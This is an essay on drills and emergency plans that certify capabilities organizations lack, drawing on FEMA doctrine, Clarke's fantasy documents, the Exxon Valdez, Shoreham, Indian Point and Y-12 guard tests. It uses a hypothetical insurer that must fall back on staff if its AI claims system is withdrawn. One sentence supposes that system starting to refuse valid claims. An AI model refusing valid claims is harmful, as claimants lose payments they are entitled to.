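# Readiness exercises that certify capabilities organizations do not have

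## What a readiness exercise is supposed to prove

A readiness exercise is a rehearsal for the loss of something an organization depends on, such as a power supply, a building or a computer system. Hospitals, banks and governments hold them partly to give their people practice and partly to show that they could carry on. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out its exercise doctrine in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which defines an exercise as any activity, "delivered through discussion or action", that develops, assesses or validates plans, procedures and capabilities. This includes both a two-hour conversation in a meeting room and a simulated earthquake with real ambulances. However, Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, note that although a completed exercise demonstrates something about preparedness, it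 is not always clear exactly what, or how much.

A hypothetical insurer has an AI system on its claims desk that decides 2,000 claims a day. The system pays, refuses or asks for more documents, and no person approves individual decisions. The insurer tells its board and its regulator that if it ever had to stop using the system, its staff could take over. Fifteen people still work on the desk, mostly on complaints and on unusual cases the system passes to them. We assume a practiced person can decide 40 claims in a working day.

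*AI authority* is the system's standing permission to decide without a person approving each step. A *withdrawal* takes that authority away, so that people must do the work without the system. The insurer might order one because the system has started to refuse valid claims, or because the regulator insists. The *fallback* is how the insurer intends to continue the service once the normal system is gone, and here it is the staff. A *reversion* is the actual change from the system to the fallback. It can happen without anyone deciding on it, since an outage at the AI supplier would force it overnight.

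The insurer's *capability* is what it can do with the people, equipment and information it has on the day, as opposed to what its plan says. FEMA's definition also requires a capability to hold under specified conditions and reach a target level of performance. "Our staff can handle claims" is therefore too vague, but "Our staff can decide 2,000 claims a day, with no more errors than now, for as long as the system is off" is specific enough that it could be shown to be false. Jackson and McKay, writing as RAND Corporation researchers, define response reliability as the probability that a response system will deliver a given level of capability at a future incident. In their example, an area has plans to feed 1,000 disaster victims for a week. Poor coordination between agencies cuts the number it can feed to 900, and several failures at once cut it to 600.

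Even with all fifteen people present and nothing broken, the claims desk can decide only 600 claims a day, at 40 per person. That leaves 1,400 a day undecided, a backlog of 7,000 after five working days. Keeping up would take 50 people. Such an insurer lacks the capability, however good its manual, and a drill that rates it ready has produced a *false pass*, which is a result of "ready" for an organization that could not do the work.

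### Three claims inside one assurance

The claim "our staff could take over" can mean three things, which imply very different capabilities. A drill might support any of them.

- *A plan exists.* The insurer has a written procedure that names who takes over and how, and the people it names know about it.
- *The parts work.* Each element does its job when somebody tries it: the control that stops the AI, the queue that sends claims to people, the handler who opens a file and reaches a correct decision.
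- *The service continues.* Claimants go on getting correct decisions at the usual rate, with the system off, until it comes back or the insurer replaces it.

Only the last of these matters to a claimant with a flooded kitchen. A plan can exist while its parts are broken. Even what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls a fantasy document, a plan that reassures its audience but has little chance of working, would support the claim that a plan exists. Working parts do not guarantee the service either. The control, the queue and all fifteen handlers may work perfectly while the backlog still grows by 1,400 a day. A service that survives is also weak evidence that the plan is good, because good staff sometimes keep a service going by ignoring a bad plan.

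Official definitions differ on what an exercise should prove. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as quoted by the German research organization Fraunhofer, defines an exercise as a simulated emergency that validates the viability of some aspect of an IT plan. FEMA's definition includes capabilities as well as plans, but an organization can satisfy it with either.

### The types of exercise

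FEMA distinguishes seven types of exercise. Seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games are discussion-based; drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based, meaning that people act in response to the scenario. Other bodies use similar categories. In *Crisis exercises*, Rouse and Parker compare five lists of exercise types from British, American and New Zealand authorities and from the oil industry. Tabletops and drills appear in all five. The names differ for the more expensive types, where the British lists have a "simulation" or "command-post" exercise roughly equivalent to FEMA's functional exercise, and "live" play roughly equivalent to its full-scale exercise.

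FEMA's doctrine does not rank the types by what they prove. For the claims desk, a ranking follows from what each type leaves out.

| Type | What happens | On the claims desk | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion (seminar, workshop) | People learn about a plan or write one | Managers draft the takeover procedure | A plan exists |
| Tabletop | A group talks through a scenario with a facilitator | Managers say whom they would call and what they would do | A plan exists and makes sense to the people in it |
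| Single-function drill | One unit carries out one task, apart from the rest | Five handlers decide 100 old claims without the AI | One part works |
| Functional | Managers run the response in real time, usually without moving people or equipment | Managers assign a day's claims while role-players report progress | Several parts work together, mainly the managerial ones |
| Full-scale | People and equipment move in real time, often across several organizations | The AI is off and staff decide a day's claims | The service continues, at that load and for that long |

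As proof of readiness, games are similar to tabletop exercises. Teams make decisions and see the consequences, sometimes under time pressure, but use no actual resources.

Jackson and McKay give the reasoning behind such a ranking. They borrow from engineering the idea of a failure mode, a particular way in which a component can break, and ask which failure modes can occur in a given exercise. Vehicles do not break down in a conference room. At the insurer's tabletop, no password expires and no handler slows down at four in the afternoon after the thirtieth file. A planner who wants a clear scenario may also leave out the confused and partly wrong information that people get in a real emergency, so the exercise cannot reveal the bad decisions that such information would cause. If none of these failures occurs, that is because of the exercise's design and has little to do with the organization.

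The single-function drill is much closer to the real work. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from its training courses, recommends drills for practicing a procedure such as an evacuation and for finding out whether people can carry out a plan as designed. The 2020 doctrine adds that drills measure results against established standards, which makes them the simplest type to score, and lists "performance in isolation" among their characteristics. Isolation removes every failure that would come from elsewhere in the system. Handlers who decide 100 old claims in a drill have complete files, but in a reversion they would depend on the queue to deliver the files, and perhaps on the AI's own notes to understand the half-finished ones.

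A full-scale exercise can test whether the service continues, but only up to the load it applies. Jackson and McKay plot reliability against incident size, and at very small incidents a fragile system looks about as good as a robust one because both have slack. The insurer could switch its AI off on a quiet day when 500 claims come in, decide all of them, and truthfully report that the service continued, but it would still be 1,400 claims short on an ordinary day.

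The cheap exercises are still useful because they can refute the big claim, even though they cannot establish it. Jackson and McKay expect that a tabletop will often expose major planning shortfalls, and if somebody at the insurer's tabletop multiplies fifteen by 40, the insurer can learn the answer without switching anything off. FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises over several years, each building on the last, which seems sensible. But the results can mislead when a reader cannot tell how far through the series an organization got. FEMA's doctrine uses the word "validate" for five of its seven types of exercise, and it lists an after-action report, the written account of strengths and weaknesses, as an outcome of all seven, including seminars. In a Federal Register notice (2026), FEMA describes these reports, together with related planning and request forms, as "used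 to validate current preparedness capabilities", and expects 471 submissions from 253 state, local and tribal governments. Some of those reports will be based on exercises in which people moved equipment, though others may be based only on discussion.

### Training people and testing them

Exercises are also meant to make people better at the work. Jackson and McKay list five common aims: planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. Because exercises are expensive, organizations sometimes combine several of these aims in one event. The standards encourage this. Under the British crisis-management standard that Rouse and Parker quote, exercises should rehearse arrangements, give staff practice, and "confirm that arrangements actually work in practice". The international vocabulary, as listed by the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, defines an exercise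 as a process to "train for, assess, practise, and improve performance".

Training and testing require different exercise designs. Suppose the head of the claims desk wants to teach. She picks claims that involve rules people have forgotten, invites the staff who most need help, and stops when someone goes wrong to explain and let them try again. A colleague who wants to know whether the desk could take over would instead take the claims as they come, use whoever is on shift, keep the clock running, and let mistakes stand so he can count them. Everything that makes her session good for the staff makes its result less informative about the desk. Jackson and McKay similarly argue that a training exercise may be unrealistic on purpose, to keep attention on a few lessons, while an evaluation needs the conditions in which things really go wrong.

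Scripted failures show the conflict on a small scale. Organizers often feed events, called injects, into a scenario, and an inject may announce that a system has broken down. This is good teaching. But as Jackson and McKay point out, announcing that the claims database is down gives no information about how often it fails. The handlers' response is informative.

Rouse, who works for an oil spill response company, and Parker, a consultant, conclude that each exercise should have one purpose, and that no amount of money will make it serve several. They add that only competent people can test arrangements. This makes sense, because if untrained handlers struggle, the insurer cannot tell whether the procedure is bad or the handlers lack practice. But if the insurer uses its five best handlers, it tests the procedure fairly but learns little about its capability, which depends on whoever would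 be working on the day of a real event.

Jackson and McKay are more relaxed about mixing aims. They think an analyst who knows which failure modes an exercise allowed for can extract evaluation data even from an event with another main purpose. The two positions are closer than they look if failures and successes are considered separately. A breakdown is usually worth knowing about, whatever the session was for. A success in a training session with coaching and hand-picked claims is much weaker evidence, because a desk that could not cope with a reversion would probably have succeeded too. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the capability exists than if it does not. A training exercise can therefore lower confidence in the fallback but can do little to raise it.

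Some published definitions distinguish exercises from tests. Under the international definition, an exercise need not carry an expectation of pass or fail, and the 2012 edition, which Fraunhofer quotes, uses "test" only for an exercise that does. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) says that organizations train personnel, exercise plans and test systems. US bank regulators made a similar distinction in their 2019 booklet on business continuity. CoNetrix's *Updated FFIEC Guidance Understanding a BCP Exercise Versus a BCP Test* quotes the booklet as saying that exercises address people, processes and systems, "whereas tests address specific aspects of a system".

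If the insurer adopted these usages together, it would set a pass mark for the control that stops the AI and for the queue, but the fifteen claims handlers would take part in an exercise without one. The insurer's fallback consists mostly of those handlers, and they are the part of it most likely to fall short.

Suppose the insurer runs the single-function drill from the table. Five handlers decide 100 old claims without the AI and get every one right, and the report to the board reads "ready". Nobody has lied, but the drill showed that one part works, and the board took it to mean that the service would continue.

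Confusion between claims cannot be the whole explanation, because bigger, properly labeled exercises would remove it. Rouse and Parker doubt that current practice is close to that standard. Too often, they write, exercises use scenarios within the organization's existing capacity and fit them into an eight-hour window, so that success is "virtually guaranteed". They also cite a digest by the UK's Emergency Planning College of lessons from 24 exercises and incidents since 2005, in which problems with communication and situational awareness recur over more than thirteen years. The digest is suggestive at best, since it does not show that the organizations had passed their drills first, and Rouse and Parker themselves say there is little good evidence on what makes an exercise effective. But their complaint is about design choices, some of which let a drill pass when a real reversion would fail,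 and an organization can make those choices at any scale, with real staff and equipment, and in good faith.

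## Fantasy documents: plans written to reassure

Most drills test a plan, and their designers usually start from the plan's assumptions about staff, equipment and timing. If nobody could carry out the plan, those assumptions are wrong before the drill begins. Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) explains why competent organizations write such plans and why other competent organizations approve them.

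A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor, or ship oil through a fragile bay, has to convince regulators, courts and neighbors that it could deal with a disaster. But hardly anyone has experience with such rare disasters, and there may be no method that works. Clarke told the environmental magazine Grist in May 2010 that there is no effective response to a large oil spill on the open sea, and that oil companies cannot say so.

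The planners therefore look for a similar danger that people do know how to handle. Electric utilities repair storm damage all the time, and Guillén (2001) notes in a review of the book that they modeled their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. Treating a reactor accident as a kind of storm lets a company claim decades of experience with it and say how long the response will take. The comparison makes a danger that nobody had any basis for estimating look like a risk of known size, which people can discuss and accept. Guillén considers this analysis the book's main contribution.

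The plan's readers can check that it is complete, names the responsible officials and uses the right technical language, but they cannot watch anyone use it, because the disaster has not happened. One of Clarke's cases is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out lines of command, replacements for dead officials and the available transport. In the early 1980s, members of a congressional committee asked who would be left to write or read letters.

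Clarke's technical term for a fantasy document is a "symbolic plan." In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010), he says that such plans promise more than officials and experts can deliver, and so cannot guide anyone in an emergency. An operational plan draws on enough experience of similar events that people have a fair chance of carrying it out. A utility's storm plan is operational because storms come often and expose its mistakes. The same utility's plan for a reactor accident may look just as thorough and still be symbolic. Clarke thinks the oil companies and governments may well believe in their plans, so a symbolic plan is not necessarily dishonest.

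The insurer from the previous section could easily do the same. Its AI system has probably been down for an afternoon at some point, when the handlers dealt with the urgent claims and the system cleared the rest the next morning. A withdrawal is different because the system does not come back to clear the remaining claims, but a plan could still treat it as a longer version of that afternoon and appear to be based on experience.

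### The Alyeska plan and the Exxon Valdez

Shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska, a company through which seven oil companies owned and operated the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the first response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares Alyeska's plan with what followed, based on ten days of interviews and document collection in Alaska that July and further telephone interviews.

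Alyeska's spill plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two thirds of them maps and equipment lists. It contained two scenarios, one for a spill of 4,000 barrels and one for 200,000 barrels, or 8.4 million gallons. Alyeska included the larger one only because state regulators insisted, gave it two pages of detail, and described such a spill as "highly unlikely".

In those two pages the planners assumed light wind, low seas, good visibility and no confusion between the agencies involved. They estimated that crews would recover half the oil at sea and another 15 percent from the shore, and that only 5 percent would remain in the environment.

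| | Alyeska's plan for a large spill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size of spill | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Booms (floating barriers that hold oil in place) | On site, with skimmers, within 2.5 to 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| People | Backup staff and equipment mobilized within 12 hours | Full emergency crew on site after at least 14 hours |
| Dispersant (a chemical that breaks up oil) | No time stated; 9 to 17 hours in the small-spill scenario | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
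| Weather | Winds of 5 knots | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles an hour |

Some of the delay was bad luck or bad management. Only one barge could carry boom to the ship. Alyeska was about to replace that barge, and the barge's 7,000 feet of boom were on shore, so reloading took ten hours. A state official who had boarded the tanker woke Alyeska's president by telephone and asked for aircraft and dispersant, some of which had to come from as far away as Arizona, but the president allegedly did not believe the report and went back to sleep.

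Clarke disagrees with the many people who concluded that the plan was sound and that Alyeska carried it out badly. The dispersant figures support him. Alyeska had less than 1 percent of the dispersant it needed, and being more alert that night would not have changed that. He also doubts that any amount of boom could have contained a slick of that size. For two days the weather was about as good as the planners had assumed, and the response still failed. The spill was only 30 percent larger than the one in Alyeska's plan, although Exxon's shipping company called the accident "worse than our worst-case scenarios".

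In its small-spill scenario, Alyeska had promised to put booms around Sawmill Bay, which had an important salmon hatchery, within six hours. No major organization did so for several days. Local fishers instead pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out.

Clarke argues that greed doesn't fully explain such a plan, even though realistic preparation is expensive. The state's environmental regulators had approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had cut back its own monitoring of ships in the area. He describes a shared habit of filtering out bad news and dwelling on the good, which here meant twelve years without a catastrophic spill. The regulators were right to demand a scenario for a large spill, but they then accepted two pages that assumed good weather.

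### Shoreham: a plan that judges examined

Some readers of the emergency plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island did not accept it, and the resulting lawsuit left an unusually detailed public record of an exercise. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) could not run the new plant without an acceptable emergency plan for the surrounding area. *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that the state and local governments refused to prepare one because they had decided that local conditions made effective planning impossible. LILCO wrote its own plan and staffed a response organization with its employees and contractors.

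In *Prosaic Organizational Failure* (1996), Clarke and Perrow use the plant to show how organizations justify increasingly complex systems with plans based on little or no experience. They argue that the organizations are persuading themselves as well as others. Perrow's CV lists work in 1986 as a consultant and witness for Suffolk County, which opposed the plant. The judges heard both sides, so their findings are better evidence than the article.

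More than 1,000 of LILCO's responders took part in the exercise on February 13, 1986, which FEMA evaluated. In one of two surprises they had prepared, FEMA's staff handed LILCO's evacuation route coordinator a note at 10:40 saying that a gravel truck and three cars were blocking an evacuation road. He sent someone to check but left the three cars out of his message, and he didn't tell his superiors or colleagues. At noon a crew set off with one tow truck, which was not enough to clear the road. The official in charge of the evacuation learned of the accident from FEMA at 12:13.

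The second note, at 11:04, described an overturned fuel truck that was leaking and might catch fire. The same coordinator again left out details when passing on the message, this time the leak and the fire risk. A road crew reached the site at 14:10, more than three hours after the note. By then, the FEMA evaluator waiting there had left for another assignment.

Traffic guides were late as well. LILCO's estimates of evacuation time assumed the guides would be at their posts when the evacuation began or soon afterwards. In the exercise, LILCO recommended evacuation at 10:24, and the last guide from one of its three staging areas reached his post at 13:26.

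In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision* (1988), a licensing board of three judges found "fundamental flaws" in LILCO's plan, serious enough to rule out reasonable assurance that the company could protect the public. The plant could not get a full-power license until they were fixed. An earlier board had approved the plan's communications system on paper, assuming that traffic guides would only carry out prearranged actions and would not need to solve problems. The new board concluded that the exercise had shown this assumption to be untenable.

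LILCO argued, reasonably, that many people would have reported a blocked road in a real evacuation. In the exercise, it said, only one man had the news, on a note, and the field workers were searching for an evaluator with a colored armband. The board accepted much of this as fact, so the exact delays should not count for much. But the defense does not explain why the coordinator kept the note to himself. LILCO's own contractor also found communication problems in drills that June and October. In the June drill, which reused the same two accidents, staff confused Route 25 with Route 25A.

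The board's chairman, Judge Frye, dissented on one point. The majority thought the plan was at fault because field workers could communicate only with their superiors, not with each other. Frye replied that the breakdowns all occurred inside the operations center, so the exercise had not tested whether contact between field workers would have helped. He seems right about that. The exercise is good evidence that LILCO could not handle surprises in 1986 but weaker evidence about which part of the plan was responsible.

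LILCO also lost an appeal about the scope of the exercise. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Decision* (1988), the appeal judges ruled that the exercise had been too narrow to meet the rules. Only one of the 48 schools in the evacuation zone had taken part, and FEMA had evaluated one ambulance and one smaller medical vehicle. The judges observed that an exercise restricted to a plan's strong points "would obviously reveal no fundamental flaws".

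LILCO held another exercise in June 1988, and FEMA found no deficiencies. LILCO had drafted the objectives, and the Commission's staff had accepted them. The plant received its license in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed to hand it over to a state agency for one dollar, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, it never generated any electricity. No real emergency ever tested the plan, so it is unclear whether LILCO had fixed it between the two exercises or the second was easier to pass.

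### Why a plan can drift away from the work

Sociologists had a general account of this gap before Clarke began his research. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that organizations adopt many of their departments, procedures and job titles because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and funding whether or not they improve the work. When an official procedure would hinder the work or has little to do with it, the organization lets the two run separately. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It lasts because people avoid close inspection and take one another's competence on trust.

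Alyeska fits this description quite well. Clarke reports that Alyeska weakened its spill response team in the early 1980s by giving other main duties to people whose only job had been to prepare for spills and respond to them. The plan that promised a rapid response dates from 1987, after Alyeska had cut back the staff who would have to carry it out.

Auditors may miss this, and the accounting scholar Michael Power explains why in *The Audit Society* (1997). They often cannot observe the work itself, or lack the expertise to judge it, so they check the organization's system for controlling the work. The organization responds by producing records that auditors can check. Power calls such audits rituals of verification because they provide comfort by following an accepted form, even when they reveal little about how well anyone does the job. At the insurer, an auditor could confirm that the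 takeover procedure has an owner, a recent review date and a signature from the head of claims, even if the desk is far too small for the work.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, extends Clarke's idea to what organizations write after a disaster. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argues that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to prove that somebody in authority has done something. Because learning from a rare event is hard to test, readers judge the report instead, much as they judged the plan. If Birkland is right, having many after-action reports is poor evidence that an organization has improved, since organizations often do not act on the lessons.

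These are theories about why a gap can persist. They do not estimate how often it does, so they do not imply that most plans are decoupled or that most audits are empty. They do suggest that a regulator's or auditor's approval is weak evidence that a plan would work, unless the approver saw somebody use it.

### Recognizing a fantasy document in advance

An obvious weakness of Clarke's concept is that the clearest proof that a plan could not work is its failure in a disaster. If the plan succeeds, people can call it operational after all. A board or a regulator would have little use for the concept if they could apply it only afterwards.

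BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico provides a partial test. The US Department of the Interior had accepted BP's assurance that it was prepared. While the oil was still flowing, Clarke predicted that the cleanup would fail. He said every previous cleanup on open water had failed, if success meant recovering 20 percent of the oil. He was right about the cleanup on the water. A federal estimate that August put skimming at about 3 percent of the oil and burning at about 5 percent, although BP had captured another 17 percent directly at the well. But Clarke admitted that he had little information about BP's planning when he made his forecast, which relied on the record of earlier spills and did not require reading the plan.

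Before a disaster, a board can check the record by asking whether anyone has ever done what the plan describes, at that scale, and with what result. In Clarke's account, the oil industry's planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup can work, and applied them to large spills with little change.

Other signs are in the document itself. At any time before 1989, someone could have compared Alyeska's dispersant stock with the amount needed for a 200,000-barrel spill. Both scenarios also stated their favorable conditions. BP's plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the sensitive wildlife, as members of Congress pointed out that June, and anyone who had tried to use the plan would probably have noticed. But reading a plan does not reveal every problem. LILCO had plenty of people, and its trouble passing on unexpected news became clear only when FEMA introduced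 some.

It is unclear how reliable these signs are. Clarke's book covers a dozen or so cases of unrealistic planning, and Guillén notes that the book also describes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. To find out how often the signs mislead, researchers would have to rate many plans and then wait for disasters to test them, which could take decades.

Guillén finds the book well researched and balanced, but his main complaint is that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents are harmful or simply have no effect. In some passages, Clarke describes organizations that write them and carry on as before. Later he suggests that the documents make people less vigilant and less inclined to learn, and that prevention may suffer because everyone believes a good response is ready. Guillén suspects that the documents do harm and wishes Clarke had supported the claim better. The Alaska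 case offers some support, since Alyeska ran down its response team and the state's environment commissioner said afterwards that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry". But twelve years without a catastrophic spill could have had the same effect even if there had been no plan.

One can also argue that symbolic plans do some good, because a society that needs oil has to live with some dangers it cannot control, and a comforting document makes this easier. Clarke told Grist that after he spoke at a conference of regulators and industry people, a man quietly agreed with him but added that "we kind of have to pretend" to have an answer. The remark can be read as cynicism or as a version of this defense. The defense seems unconvincing, because if people would accept the danger anyway, they do not need the document, and if they would not, it has misled them about something they had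 a right to decide.

Two other benefits are more plausible. Writing a plan makes people from different organizations meet and agree on who does what, and Clarke himself calls parts of the Alaskan plans "fine models" of preparation. A written plan also gives critics something to test. The judges at Shoreham could compare LILCO's performance with its assumptions about traffic guides because LILCO had written them down. But this benefit depends on somebody making the comparison.

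Clarke concludes that organizations should admit their limits, and that society would be safer and fairer if they could. For the insurer, this would mean telling its regulator that, without the AI, its staff could decide about 600 claims a day. The regulator could then decide whether to require more staff or a smaller role for the AI.

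## How scripts and advance notice make a drill easy to pass

An organization with a realistic plan can still run an unrealistic drill. Suppose the insurer gives its managers a month's notice that staff will take over from the AI on the second Tuesday in March. The managers find 35 former claims handlers in other departments and borrow them for the day. Together with the 15 regular staff, they decide all 2,000 of the day's claims. This is a full-scale exercise at a normal load, and the report to the board is accurate. But on Wednesday the 35 return to their own jobs, and the regular staff can decide only 600 claims a day without them.

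Nobody at the insurer cheated, but the month's notice removed the main difficulty of a sudden reversion, which is finding enough people. Organizers can make a drill easier at almost every stage, from choosing the scenario to deciding to pause and restart. They usually do so for a respectable reason, such as safety or cost.

### Agreeing on the scenario and the scope

In 2002, New York's governor ordered a review of emergency preparedness around the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City. About 298,000 people lived within ten miles of the plant. James Lee Witt Associates, a consulting firm run by a former head of FEMA, conducted the review. Its report, *Review of Emergency Preparedness of Areas Adjacent to Indian Point and Millstone* (2003), describes how the local exercises came about.

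Planning started a year ahead. The plant's operator wrote the accident scenario in coordination with the state and counties whose response the exercise would test, though the individual responders may not have seen it. FEMA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the scenario at least 60 days before the exercise. The state and counties also agreed with FEMA on which of its 33 objectives they would demonstrate, and recorded their choices in "Extent-of-Play Agreements".

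Some of this bargaining is unavoidable, since no county can evacuate its population for practice, but it limits what a pass can show. In 1996 and 1998, the four counties around the plant used interviews with school officials and "bus runs" to demonstrate that they could protect schoolchildren. A bus run could mean driving an empty bus to the children's destination or only interviewing the driver. FEMA's reports listed nothing to correct at the schools. In 2000, evaluators put three schools in Rockland County through actual drills, and all three failed to show that they could protect the children. That year, the evaluators found no problems at the schools where they only held interviews.

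Three schools are a small sample, and their problems may have been new, but the contrast within a single year suggests that the interviews were missing something. Officials at the three schools then received training, and by the end of November they told evaluators that they knew the plans. The evaluators appear to have checked this with more interviews.

The scenarios were also easier than some accidents would be. Federal guidance covers radioactive releases that begin within half an hour, but James Lee Witt Associates concluded that the exercises did not test such fast releases enough. The exercises also did not make officials deal with large numbers of people fleeing without instructions. In the September 2002 exercise, organizers did send Westchester County a message that parents' cars were causing congestion at two schools. The county sent police officers, and a report came back that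 they had resolved it. The reviewers saw nobody check whether other schools had the same problem. In a drill, traffic jams exist only where organizers send a message about them, so officials can wait for the next message without making anything worse.

The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident found similar choices in the national drills. The government had held a large nuclear drill every year, but without assuming a severe accident or one combined with a natural disaster. In the commission's view, the drills lost substance as they grew and served mainly to keep up appearances. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to severe accidents at several reactors at once.

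GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2003) reports that FEMA disagreed with some of the issues raised in a draft of the Indian Point review but thought several were worth considering. The NRC objected that the draft gave "undue weight" to a terrorist attack. This objection doesn't affect the school results, which come from FEMA's own exercise report.

### Notice and preparation

An organization that knows the date of an exercise can prepare for it, even if the scenario is demanding. Indian Point held a practice exercise on September 5, 2002, before its evaluated exercise on September 24. The practice revealed a problem with the dedicated telephone line for alerting the state and counties, and outdated numbers for the backup fax. The line worked adequately in the evaluated exercise. The practice was useful, but it meant that the evaluators saw equipment that people had just checked. If an accident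 had happened on September 4, staff would have had to rely on the faulty line and the old fax numbers.

Engineers call this kind of preparation *preconditioning*. The NRC's *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability* (1998), a guide for the agency's inspectors, defines it as altering or adjusting the physical condition of equipment before a required test. For example, a periodic test checks that a safety valve still opens within a required time. If a technician lubricates the valve stem first, the valve may pass a test it would otherwise have failed.

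The NRC's remedy is to test equipment "as found", in whatever condition ordinary use has left it. The guide allows a plant to prepare equipment before a test if the protection this gives people or equipment outweighs the benefit of testing as found. The plant must evaluate and document the preparation in advance. The table shows some of the NRC's examples, with rough equivalents on the claims desk.

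| Preparation | NRC's view | On the claims desk |
|---|---|---|
| Lubricating valve stems just before timing the valves | Unacceptable | A refresher course the day before the drill |
| Timing a valve that has just opened and closed during the test of another valve | Unacceptable | Drilling the same handlers twice in a day and scoring the second attempt |
| Releasing gas from a pump every week, but testing the pump at random times | Acceptable | Monthly practice without the AI, with the drill on a random day |
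| Clearing water from a type of diesel engine that tends to collect it and could be damaged | Acceptable for a limited number of starts, if the plant assesses how much water came out | Keeping urgent claims out of the drill to protect claimants, and reporting how many there were |

In the second example, a single switch opened both valves, so testing the first valve also exercised the second shortly before staff timed it. The NRC warns that a convenient schedule can unintentionally have the same effect. One of its questions for inspectors is whether the equipment would have failed without the preparation, and the insurer's Tuesday drill would have failed without it.

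Testing people without letting them prepare is harder, but real events sometimes do it. In February 2000, Indian Point had a real alert. The technical support center should have been staffed within 60 minutes but took 90, and the full team took 2 hours and 51 minutes. Accounting for everyone on the site took 138 minutes instead of 30. In the same quarter, both reactors scored above 90 percent on the NRC's measure of drill performance. That measure covers other tasks, such as classifying the emergency correctly and notifying the counties on time, so the scores don't contradict the delays, but someone who saw only the scores would probably have expected a faster response.

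The Millstone plant in Connecticut also scored at least 90 percent. In 2001, an NRC inspector watched an unannounced communication test there. The operator took about 80 minutes just to find enough people to start up the emergency centers, which were supposed to be running within 60.

The fair amount of notice for a drill depends on the event it simulates. A hurricane usually gives days of warning, and a regulator might give the insurer a month to stop using its AI. The Tuesday drill is reasonable evidence that the insurer could work without its AI for one planned day, given a month's warning and the same 35 borrowed people. But it is very little evidence that the insurer could handle an overnight outage at the AI supplier.

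### What the guards at Y-12 knew

Knowing what a drill will contain can help even more than knowing its date. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapons parts and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Each live test of its guards against mock attackers costs between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulates attacks on a computer and checks some of the results with live tests. On June 26, 2003, the guards faced four mock attacks. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four.

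The site manager found this suspicious and began an inquiry. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two members of the guard force had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before they took part in the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their directions to others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. Guards also told them that, after the first attack, the order of the other three had spread through the lower ranks. The inspectors concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

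It is unclear how much the preview changed the outcome. Computer simulations can be wrong, and the guards might have won anyway. The live test was supposed to help show whether they could win, but it couldn't do that after the leak.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s and said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether there would be a diversion. About three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, the guards reportedly learned the target, where the diversion would be and the exact number of attackers.

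According to other accounts, managers replaced less prepared guards with the best ones and kept armed relief staff on standby, which could add six or seven defenders to a normal shift. The accounts also described trucks parked where guards could use them as cover, and some guards who disabled the sensors that register simulated gunshots by putting the batteries in backwards or covering the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

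The inspectors found the testimony compelling, but they had no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the security contractor, denied leaking anything. They said the company focused its training on the site's most vulnerable areas, which the tests also focused on, so a guard could mistake ordinary training for a leak. This could explain some of the accounts, though probably not the one about the exact number of attackers.

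Wackenhut also helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on an evaluation of its performance. The inspectors recommended that DOE consider whether one contractor should both provide the guards and help plan their tests. Wackenhut had already addressed the use of standby guards by essentially applying as-found testing to people. It took a "snapshot" of where everybody was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions.

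In July 2012, three peace activists broke into Y-12, and a month later DOE began an inspection that included tests of the guards' knowledge and skills. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how this time the guards obtained the test itself. According to a news report, *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had emailed it to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". They said they had not noticed the headline identifying it as a test key. The inspector general doubted the claim that nobody had meant to cheat but could not disprove it.

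### Emergencies that pilots expect

The Y-12 case doesn't show how much advance knowledge matters, because nobody ran the same attacks against guards who had not seen the simulations. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots made that kind of comparison in a flight simulator. Airline pilots regularly practice emergencies and take tests on them, and they usually know which ones are coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three of these emergencies: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots faced each one in the familiar form used in training and also less predictably, as it might occur on a real flight.

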